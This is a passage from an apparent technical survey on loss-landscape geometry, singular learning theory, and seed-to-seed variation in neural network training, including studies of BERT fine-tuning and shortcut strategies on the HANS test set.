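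Depth has the opposite effect. In linear models, the chance that guess and check fits the measurements but fails to generalise falls in proportion to 1/depth, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so a deep model's random draws already resemble the right answer. Unlike the width theorem, it also assumes each draw is rescaled to a fixed overall size.

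Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems, and guess and check showed the same trends with a variant of the ReLU. But Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling improved in wider ReLU networks. The two results are compatible because the width theorem doesn't cover those networks, but together they suggest that no simple rule about width holds for all architectures.

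### The local learning coefficient

The volume of a basin depends on which loss threshold we choose. The local learning coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as the threshold gets lower. It comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. For small ε,

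V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient and c and m are constants. The logarithm disappears when m = 1, as in most of the examples here. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give an equivalent definition based on halving the threshold:

λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2)/V(ε)] as ε approaches 0.

In the two-weight network, the loss at a small distance t from the curve of minima near (1, 1) is about t², so the settings with loss at most ε form a strip extending about √ε on each side of the curve. Along a stretch of length ℓ, the strip has an area of about 2ℓ√ε, so λ = ½. Halving ε multiplies the area by 2^−½, or about 0.71.

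A regular model has a single bowl-shaped minimum. For example, with the loss ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)², the settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of area 2πε, so λ = 1. In general, a regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, because each direction with ordinary curvature contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss doesn't change contributes nothing.

Rescaling changes c but not the coefficient λ. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is still proportional to √ε. The logarithm matters where curves of minima cross. If the correct answer in the two-weight network were 0, the minima would be the two axes, and at the origin V(ε) would be proportional to √ε · log(1/ε), so λ would still be ½ but m would be 2.

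Exact values of λ are known for a few larger networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks with one hidden layer and the activation function σ(z) = z². If a network has K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, provided K isn't too large. Each hidden unit has d + p weights, but rescaling them makes one direction redundant. With one hidden unit, one input and one output, the formula gives ½, as for the two-weight network.

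### Free energy and the Bayesian preference

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. It starts with a prior φ, which gives the probabilities before it has seen any data, and then raises the probability of settings that fit the n training examples well. The probability it gives to a region U around a solution w* is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−n·L(w)) φ(w) dw,

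where L is the average training loss. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z(U), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe proved that, apart from smaller terms,

F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n.

The formula can be derived roughly as follows. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum have a weight in the integral comparable to that of the solution itself, and settings with a much higher loss contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n·L(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^−λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula's two terms.

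For two solutions A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is then about

exp(n·(L_B − L_A)) · n^(λ_B − λ_A).

If the losses are equal, the first factor is 1 and the learner favours the solution with the lower coefficient. With coefficients of 10 for A and 12 for B and 1,000 training examples, it favours A by a factor of about a million. If the losses differ, the first factor dominates once there are enough examples. For instance, if B's loss is 0.01 lower and we ignore the smaller terms, the learner favours A up to about 1,460 examples and B after that.

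Solutions that behave differently can have the same coefficient λ. In the model g = a·x1 + b·x2, λ is ½ at both (a, b) = (1, 0) and (a, b) = (0, 1), because the training loss is equally flat along the line that joins them.

### Whether gradient descent follows the same rule

The idea that gradient descent also favours solutions with a lower coefficient is an unproven hypothesis. Wang and Murfet acknowledge this and offer some indirect support. When they reweighted the training data to raise one solution's coefficient, training became less likely to reach that solution. Pakman and colleagues note that one well-known argument for treating stochastic gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

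There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that gradient descent samples solutions as a Bayesian learner would. It reduces the error in steep directions much faster than in flat ones, so after a limited time its solutions are distributed differently. Random noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually correct this, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that the noise in real training is stronger in steep directions.

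Cullen and colleagues add that the formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, not as training continues on the same examples. They apply the theory to grokking, or delayed generalisation, which they interpret as training moving from a memorising basin to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. The theory explains why a Bayesian learner would favour the second basin, but not when training reaches it. In their experiments on clock arithmetic, the estimated coefficient did follow the start of generalisation.

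Fan and colleagues found that basins in their clock-arithmetic networks shrank steadily while test accuracy rose, which looks like the opposite result. Both findings could be correct, since a basin with a lower λ can still have a smaller volume at a given threshold if its constant c is small enough. But the two groups used different networks and estimates, so this explanation remains untested.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the parts of a network that matter most for a task are also the parts whose weights the data constrain most tightly. This is a different prediction of the theory, and they didn't test whether training prefers low coefficients. They used Pythia-1B, a language model with about one billion weights, and the task of choosing the right closing bracket in a nested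 sequence. At 154 points during training, they measured the local loss landscape of 144 components and removed each component's output to see how much the predictions changed.

At the end of training, components with higher estimated coefficients tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also compared changes between neighbouring points in training. Changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced each component's importance with the median across the model, so most of the relationship reflects a trend that the whole model shares.

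Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient, which averages the loss over random settings near the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, these settings changed each weight by several times its typical size and altered the predictions, so they weren't near the solution. When they kept the settings close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate was almost entirely a count of directions with enough curvature. This count kept rising as they included weaker curvatures, so it didn't settle on a single value. The coefficient is therefore hard to measure in a network of this size, which makes it even harder to check whether training favours low values.

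### How the optimizer changes the result

If volume alone decided where training ends, the choice of optimizer would make little difference to the kind of solution. Many optimizers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, before each step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·P·∇L.

In the model g = a·x1 + b·x2, ordinary gradient descent goes from the origin to (½, ½). If P multiplies the slope for a by 4 and leaves the slope for b unchanged, a grows four times as fast and training ends at (0.8, 0.2). Both solutions fit the training data, but for the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 the first returns 0 and the second returns 0.6. This loss is convex, so the optimizer can affect the solution even in a convex problem with more than one minimum.

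Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, rather than mainly for speed. An architecture determines which functions a network can express, but the optimizer helps determine which of these training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues tested this by training small networks on three versions of MNIST, one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss for another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained from the same starting weights with AdamW or stochastic gradient descent, and their hidden values varied in fewer directions.

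An optimizer can also lead training to solutions with many weights close to zero, which are easier to compress. Pascanu and colleagues describe a preconditioner that makes the step for each weight proportional to a power of the weight's size. Small weights then hardly move unless the network can't reduce the loss in any other way. This slows training. They acknowledge that changing how the model expresses its weights can have the same effect, but changing the optimizer is more practical for a large model that has already been trained. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a general test.

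*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and uses it to choose the direction of each step. Yu and Morozov trained four kinds of small network on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network that reads each image in pieces, and an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs each image. They started 75 runs of each network with each optimizer and kept the 48 with the lowest training loss.

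Stochastic gradient descent and L-BFGS reached similar test losses when each run was stopped at its lowest test loss. But the L-BFGS solutions lay further apart in weight space and, in every network except the autoencoder, the best curved paths between them reached higher losses. With longer training, L-BFGS achieved a much lower training loss than stochastic gradient descent, but its test loss then rose sharply in every network except the autoencoder.

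These results show that two training methods can reach different kinds of solution with similar test losses, but they don't show which part of the method is responsible. L-BFGS estimates curvature and used all the training images at every step, while stochastic gradient descent used batches of 64, so the difference could come from the curvature estimates, the lack of noise or both. The difference also varied with the architecture: among the runs stopped at their lowest test loss, the two optimizers' solutions formed clearly separate groups for the autoencoder and the recurrent network, but almost overlapped for the other two networks.

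## How much repeated training runs differ on ordinary tests

Two classifiers that choose between the same two labels disagree on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each is 90% accurate, their disagreement rate (the share of inputs on which they disagree) is between 0% and 20%. If their mistakes are independent, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Repeated runs of one training recipe usually disagree less than they would if their errors were spread evenly over all inputs, because some inputs are hard for every run. If a share ε of all runs gets a particular input wrong, two runs with different seeds disagree on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε). When ε is 10% for every input, the average disagreement is 18%, but it falls to 0% if every run fails on the same tenth of the inputs.

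The rate at which two runs disagree is often close to their error rate. Jiang and colleagues explained this in 2021 by a property called class-wise calibration, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a short proof. A training recipe is calibrated if, for example, among the images that 30% of its runs label "cat", 30% really are cats. With two labels, take the inputs that a share q of the runs label positive. Two runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If a share q of these inputs really is positive, the true label is distributed like another run's prediction, so a run is also wrong with probability 2q(1 − q).

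In practice, this holds only approximately. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 10.7% of the images, close to their error rate of 10%. On ImageNet, however, their networks disagreed on only 21% of the images, with an error rate of 28%.

### Which random choices matter

Summers and Dinneen compared the sources of randomness by training 100 networks for each source, varying that source and fixing the others. Varying only the starting weights, the data order, the augmentation or the hardware effects produced a disagreement rate between 10.5% and 10.7%. Varying all of them together produced a rate of 10.7%.

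They then looked for the smallest change that has this effect. They changed the last bit of one first-layer weight's starting value, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage points after the first epoch and by 10 points after the third, but were almost equal by the end of training, at 90.0% and 90.1%. Networks that started one bit apart still disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images.

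The table shows results for several networks. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across runs, in percentage points. The last column is the gain in accuracy from averaging the predictions of two networks.

| Network and data | Spread of accuracy | Disagreement, all sources | Disagreement, one bit | Gain from averaging two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 20.1% | 19.8% | 2.2 points |
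| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 1.8 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.8 points |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.10 | 20.7% | 20.6% | 1.9 points |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.07 points |

The ImageNet networks had one of the smallest spreads in accuracy but the highest disagreement rate. A stable test score is therefore poor evidence that repeated runs give the same predictions. The one-bit change had a clearly smaller effect than full randomness only on MNIST, where the networks were more than 99% accurate.

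Jordan replicated the main result by multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs on CIFAR-10, pairs of networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. The small change had less effect after short training runs, evidently because the difference needs time to grow. Those pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of the images, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with different seeds.

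This explains why the effects of the different sources of randomness don't sum. Once two runs have diverged completely, their solutions are like independent draws from everything the training procedure can produce, and more randomness can't make them more independent. This may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether starting weights or data order matters more. In Jordan's experiments, varying one source gave 25% to 40% less variation than varying all three when training lasted one epoch, but the same amount when it lasted 64 epochs.

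Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness was present from the start.

### Whether more precise starting weights would help

In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Andrew Ly and Pulin Gong argue that storing numbers more precisely wouldn't make training more repeatable. If they are right, coarse storage isn't the reason a one-bit change matters.

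Their argument is about which starting weights lead to which outcome. Suppose two runs start a distance ε apart, and let f(ε) be the probability that they end in different outcomes. If a smooth boundary separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to another, f(ε) is proportional to ε, so starting weights that are ten times as precise make a different outcome ten times less likely. More generally,

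f(ε) ∝ ε^φ,

and the closer φ is to zero, the less precision helps. It can be zero if the starting points for one outcome are full of holes, at every scale, that lead to other outcomes. Mathematicians call such a set riddled. Ly and Gong show that a network with two hidden units meets the known conditions for riddling when the learning rate is high.

They then looked for signs of riddling in about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example is a 12-layer image classifier trained on MNIST with half the labels randomised. Some units in its last hidden layer shrink to zero during training, and the outcome is the set of units that do. They counted 1,772 different outcomes on one small grid of starting points. The estimate of φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε, even on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly. Two starting points that differed only in the lowest bit of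 one weight led to different outcomes 48% of the time.

The effect on predictions was much smaller, but it also persisted however close together the networks had started, with pairs disagreeing on about 2.9% of inputs. The experiments can't show that this pattern continues below the computer's numerical precision, and Ly and Gong describe riddling in large networks as a candidate explanation. Two runs with exactly the same starting weights, data and calculations still give the same network. In most of the set-ups Ly and Gong tested, a lower learning rate also made networks that started close together end up alike, but those networks performed worse.

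### Test-set variance and true variance

When two runs score 94.3% and 94.6%, the second network may be better, or it may have scored higher on this test set by chance. Jordan separated these possibilities by training a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

The simplest check was to split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing the seed with the highest score would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images.

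Jordan found that the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent, so knowing whether a run got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the runs would get both right, and 21.8% did.

If errors are independent in this way, each test image is like a coin flip with its own probability εᵢ of an error. The accuracy on n images then varies from run to run even if all the networks are equally good. Subtracting this part gives an estimate of the true variance, meaning the variance in accuracy over the whole distribution that the test images come from:

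true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [test-set variance − (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

The coin flips alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost as much as the observed 0.149. The estimated true standard deviation is 0.033 points. For a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points, compared with 0.118 on the test set.

Calibration also makes it possible to predict the noise without repeating the training. With two labels, an input that a share q of the runs label positive contributes q(1 − q) to the variance, exactly half of what it contributes to the error rate. If all runs are equally good, the variance on a test set of n examples is therefore about

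error rate / 2n.

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, so two equally good networks will often differ by 0.3 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between the tasks.

This supports the view that most run-to-run variance in accuracy is harmless. A developer who fully trains a standard classifier can expect almost any seed to do equally well on average. This doesn't hold for networks trained too briefly. After four epochs, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.52 points, nearly all of the observed 0.56.

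It also isn't true of some unstable training recipes. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with only 3,668 training examples.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

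Removing the true variance leaves noise of about 0.8 points for both models, so nearly all of the difference in their variation is real. Training BERT-large several times and keeping the best model is worthwhile, but doing the same for BERT-base mostly picks a run that scored well by chance. Mosbach and colleagues had earlier suggested that BERT-large becomes more stable when the learning rate is raised gradually at the start, training runs longer at a lower rate, and the optimizer is corrected.

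### What equal average accuracy leaves open

Jordan's argument is about average accuracy, and the networks in it still disagree on about 5% of the test images. The argument depends on this disagreement, because test scores vary by chance when different runs get different images wrong. These errors cancel out for a developer, but a patient whose medical scan is one of the disputed images gets a diagnosis that depends on the random seed. Such models belong to a Rashomon set, the statisticians' term for all models of a given class with nearly the same error.

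Predictions can vary while average accuracy stays the same, so two findings about the learning rate can both be true of the same recipe. Jordan found that accuracy was highest at the largest learning rate for which true accuracy hardly varied between runs. Doubling that rate increased the estimated true variance fivefold. Ly and Gong found that the best learning rate often falls in the range where nearby starts lead to different predictions.

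Stable overall accuracy could also hide differences between groups of inputs. If some runs were one point better on half of the inputs and one point worse on the other half, and the rest were the reverse, overall accuracy wouldn't vary at all. Jordan found only five pairs of test images whose errors departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points, but this doesn't rule out such a pattern, because a one-point shift would make a typical pair depart from independence by only 0.01 points.

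The argument also doesn't apply to data unlike the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories, the true standard deviation between the thousand ImageNet networks was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large as on ordinary ImageNet images. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst on drawings would probably differ in accuracy by more than a point. Jordan found similar but smaller effects on two other collections that differed from the training data, and couldn't explain them. A hundred BERT models varied even more when tested on unfamiliar sentences.

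### Why ensembles gain from disagreement

An ensemble's gain in accuracy depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap. Suppose three two-label classifiers are each 90% accurate and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. If they make identical mistakes, it is right only 90% of the time.

Trained networks lie between these extremes. Their errors are nearly independent between images, but two networks tend to fail on the same hard images, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most runs make. In the table of Summers and Dinneen's results, averaging two networks helps more where the networks disagree more. Jordan provides a cleaner comparison between two training recipes that both averaged 87.5% accuracy. One used no augmentation, and the other used augmentation but only a fifth of the training data.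 The networks trained without augmentation varied more in accuracy from run to run, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for the other recipe.

Averaging also makes predictions more repeatable. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, while two separate ensembles disagreed on 6.9% with two members each, 4.1% with five and 2.0% with twenty. Averaging replaces one run's answer with something closer to the average answer across runs of the same training recipe, but it doesn't show which network is right about a disputed image.

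In the one-bit experiments, averaging two networks whose starting weights differed by one bit raised accuracy by 1.82 points, the same as averaging two with different random starting weights. This suggests that the members of a deep ensemble needn't start far apart, though researchers often attribute the success of deep ensembles to the variety of solutions that separate random starts lead to.

Ensemble members saved from a single run seem to be less useful than separately trained ones. Summers and Dinneen saved five networks from one run, much as Garipov and colleagues did. Two such ensembles disagreed on 6.1% of the images, compared with 4.1% for ensembles of five separately trained networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the five saved networks together had only the training time of one ordinary network.

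Ensembles help language models too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited the training data to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) but allowed unlimited computation. It extrapolated that a single well-tuned model would approach a loss of 3.43 as its size grew without limit, while an ensemble of 300-million-weight models would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit. An ensemble of three of these models already had a loss below 3.43.

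They attribute this to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data with several useful features, any one of which is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only one, and which one depends on the seed, so an ensemble covers more of them. The best members for a large ensemble were not the best single models. With more epochs and less weight decay, each member overfitted more, but the ensemble's estimated limit fell to 3.27. Training one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the benefit doesn't require running every member.

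### Language models trained from different seeds

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so most evidence about the effect of seeds comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia models to ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs use the same collection of English text, but the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

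Average scores were stable. On four question sets where the models did better than guessing, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-weight models and were the only runs whose training loss suddenly jumped.

The answers to individual questions were much less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

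κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Between seeds, it peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 63% of them.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the ten seeds give to every possible next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree exactly. They found four phases in the 143,000 training steps:

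1. Until about step 16, all models give every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence barely changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is. Every seed learns the same frequencies, so the models quickly become more alike.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, the models start to use the preceding text, each in a different way, and the divergence rises sharply.
4. After step 2,000, the models slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest ones end about as far apart as they began.

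Each model's loss falls throughout, even in the third phase, so models can move closer to the truth while moving further from each other. Suppose the next word after some phrase is "tea" 80% of the time, "milk" 10% and "soup" 10%. Two models that give each word a probability of one third make identical predictions. If one moves to 60% tea, 30% milk and 10% soup, and the other to 60% tea, 10% milk and 30% soup, both are closer to the truth, but they now disagree.

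The models differed most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and agreed more on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, divergence was higher at the end of training than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase begins at about the time models form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They suggest that these heads stabilise training, but the only evidence is the timing. The changing learning rate at the start of training may also have affected the early phases.

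### Seeds in fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85% and pairs of models agreed on 95% of the questions. On COPA, where a model chooses the more likely of two causes or effects, average accuracy was 73% and agreement was 68%.

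If their mistakes were unrelated, two models would agree on about 75% of BoolQ questions and 61% of COPA questions. The BoolQ models share most of their mistakes. Both models in a pair were wrong on about 12% of the questions, and they disagreed on only 5%, so a low disagreement rate between seeds can mean that the models are wrong in the same way. The disagreement rate is also far below the models' 15% error rate, so the approximate equality between disagreement and error doesn't hold here.

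On COPA, agreement was not much higher than it would be if the runs' mistakes were unrelated, and accuracy also varied widely between seeds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small training sets may be one reason for such instability. But across all the tasks, the correlation between training-set size and agreement was only 0.41, and five seeds are too few for precise estimates.

### Capabilities that only some seeds acquire

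On some tasks, the scores from different seeds form two clusters instead of spreading around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs solved most of the longer sums and others solved few, so the average accuracy was not typical of either group.

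Variation between random seeds may explain emergent capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train one model of each size. If the probability of success rises gradually from 20% to 80% as models grow, a series of single runs can jump from failure to success at a size that depends on the seeds. In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs increased mostly gradually. The first successes appeared at smaller sizes, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer.

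The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any digit, which changes smoothly as the predictions change. They used this measure to check whether the clusters came from strict marking, which counts a 40-digit answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong.

Their evidence about larger language models is less direct because they didn't train these models from scratch. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because its models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored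 at about the guessing level or above. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format rather than differences in knowledge of the subjects.

### The explanation through attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the ten Pythia seeds of each size to study when a capability appears. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. All ten models learned this at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. When a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer jumped between one saved copy and the next.

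An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. Before the jump, the important heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated on the previous token and another on the position to copy from. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues carried out a transplant:

1. Take the copies of the model saved just before and just after the jump, and give both the same text.
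2. Replace the attention weights of one head in the earlier copy with those from the later copy, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, and select the 16 with the largest effects.
4. Replace the attention weights of all 16 together.

This recovered most of the improvement without any other change to the earlier copy. Results were similar on three other tasks, including one in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

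The experiment is good evidence that the missing attention patterns were limiting the model's performance. It doesn't show that these patterns are all a model needs, because the earlier copy may already have learned everything else. The experiment also tests only single prompts, although Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings hold for larger sets of prompts.

To study why these patterns are hard to learn, they trained transformers on strings of 16 random bits. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, so the model has to learn which three positions matter for each output. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. In one drop they examined, two attention heads had learned to attend to the right positions for one of the outputs. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.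 When the researchers guided the attention towards the right positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

Furman and colleagues' analysis suggests that this parity problem has very flat saddle points. Small differences between seeds could greatly change how long training takes to escape one. Some runs that lack a capability at the end of training may therefore just need more time. The Pythia runs all stop at the same step, so they can't show whether the small models that failed would eventually have succeeded.

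## Equal test scores, unequal results on unfamiliar data

The accuracy of Jordan's thousand ImageNet classifiers varied several times as much on drawings as on ordinary photographs. Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. The models were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy on one simple kind of unfamiliar sentence ranged from 0% to 66%.

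### A hundred BERT models and a shortcut

The task was natural language inference, in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy and colleagues used MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the label.

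On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All the models were right on 66% of the pairs and all were wrong on 5%.

In MNLI, a premise that contains all the words of the hypothesis usually implies it, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut. An earlier test set called HANS includes pairs for which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. A model that always uses the shortcut gets every such pair wrong. Guessing gets half of them right, since HANS has only two labels, "implies" and "doesn't imply". The table shows the accuracy of the 100 models on five kinds of pair that break the shortcut.

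| Kind of pair | Example (the first sentence doesn't imply the second) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
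| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Even the best runs did little better than guessing, so none learned to use sentence structure reliably. The runs differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues replicated the result with a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. HANS accuracy also depended on the pretraining seed, which McCoy and colleagues had kept fixed.

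McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the one a run ends at depends on chance. They didn't examine the surface.

### Basins and strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) did so with the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They first compared the five best and the five worst models on the HANS pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut. The loss on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed low along straight lines between models in the same group, but there were clear barriers between the groups. This was unexpected because models fine-tuned from one pretrained network usually share a basin. The order of the hidden units doesn't seem to explain the barriers, since a matching method like that of Ainsworth and colleagues left every unit in place.

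Juneja and colleagues then sorted all the models into clusters:

1. For every pair of models, measure the loss at intervals of one-tenth along the line between them, on a sample of 512 ordinary examples.
2. Find the highest barrier on any segment of that line. They call this the convexity gap.
3. Treat the gap as a distance and apply spectral clustering, a standard method that groups items separated by short distances.

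The second step can find bumps that the usual barrier misses. If the loss along a line goes 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3, 0.5, it never rises above its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.15 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

The method found a large cluster and a small one. On the pairs that break the shortcut, models averaged 30.1% accuracy in the large cluster and 9.6% in the small one. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted this accuracy much better than its sharpness did. In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, so more training would probably not have changed their strategy.

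However, models in the large cluster tended to do worse on sentence pairs where a different shortcut fails. This shortcut assumes that a premise implies every complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in one basin tend to use shortcuts that require some grasp of sentence structure, while models in the other tend to use shortcuts that depend only on which words appear.

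The evidence for this link between basins and strategies has several weaknesses:

- The small cluster contains only 12 models.
- Its models were also slightly worse on the ordinary MNLI test, at 83.9% compared with 84.4%. On duplicate questions, the ordinary score separated the clusters more clearly than the score on unfamiliar questions did.
- On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models lay outside the main basin.
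- RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters.
- Plain distance in weight space also predicted the strategies well, so the barriers may not be what matters.

Loss rises along a straight line between models in different basins, but Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between models from the two groups along which loss stays nearly constant.

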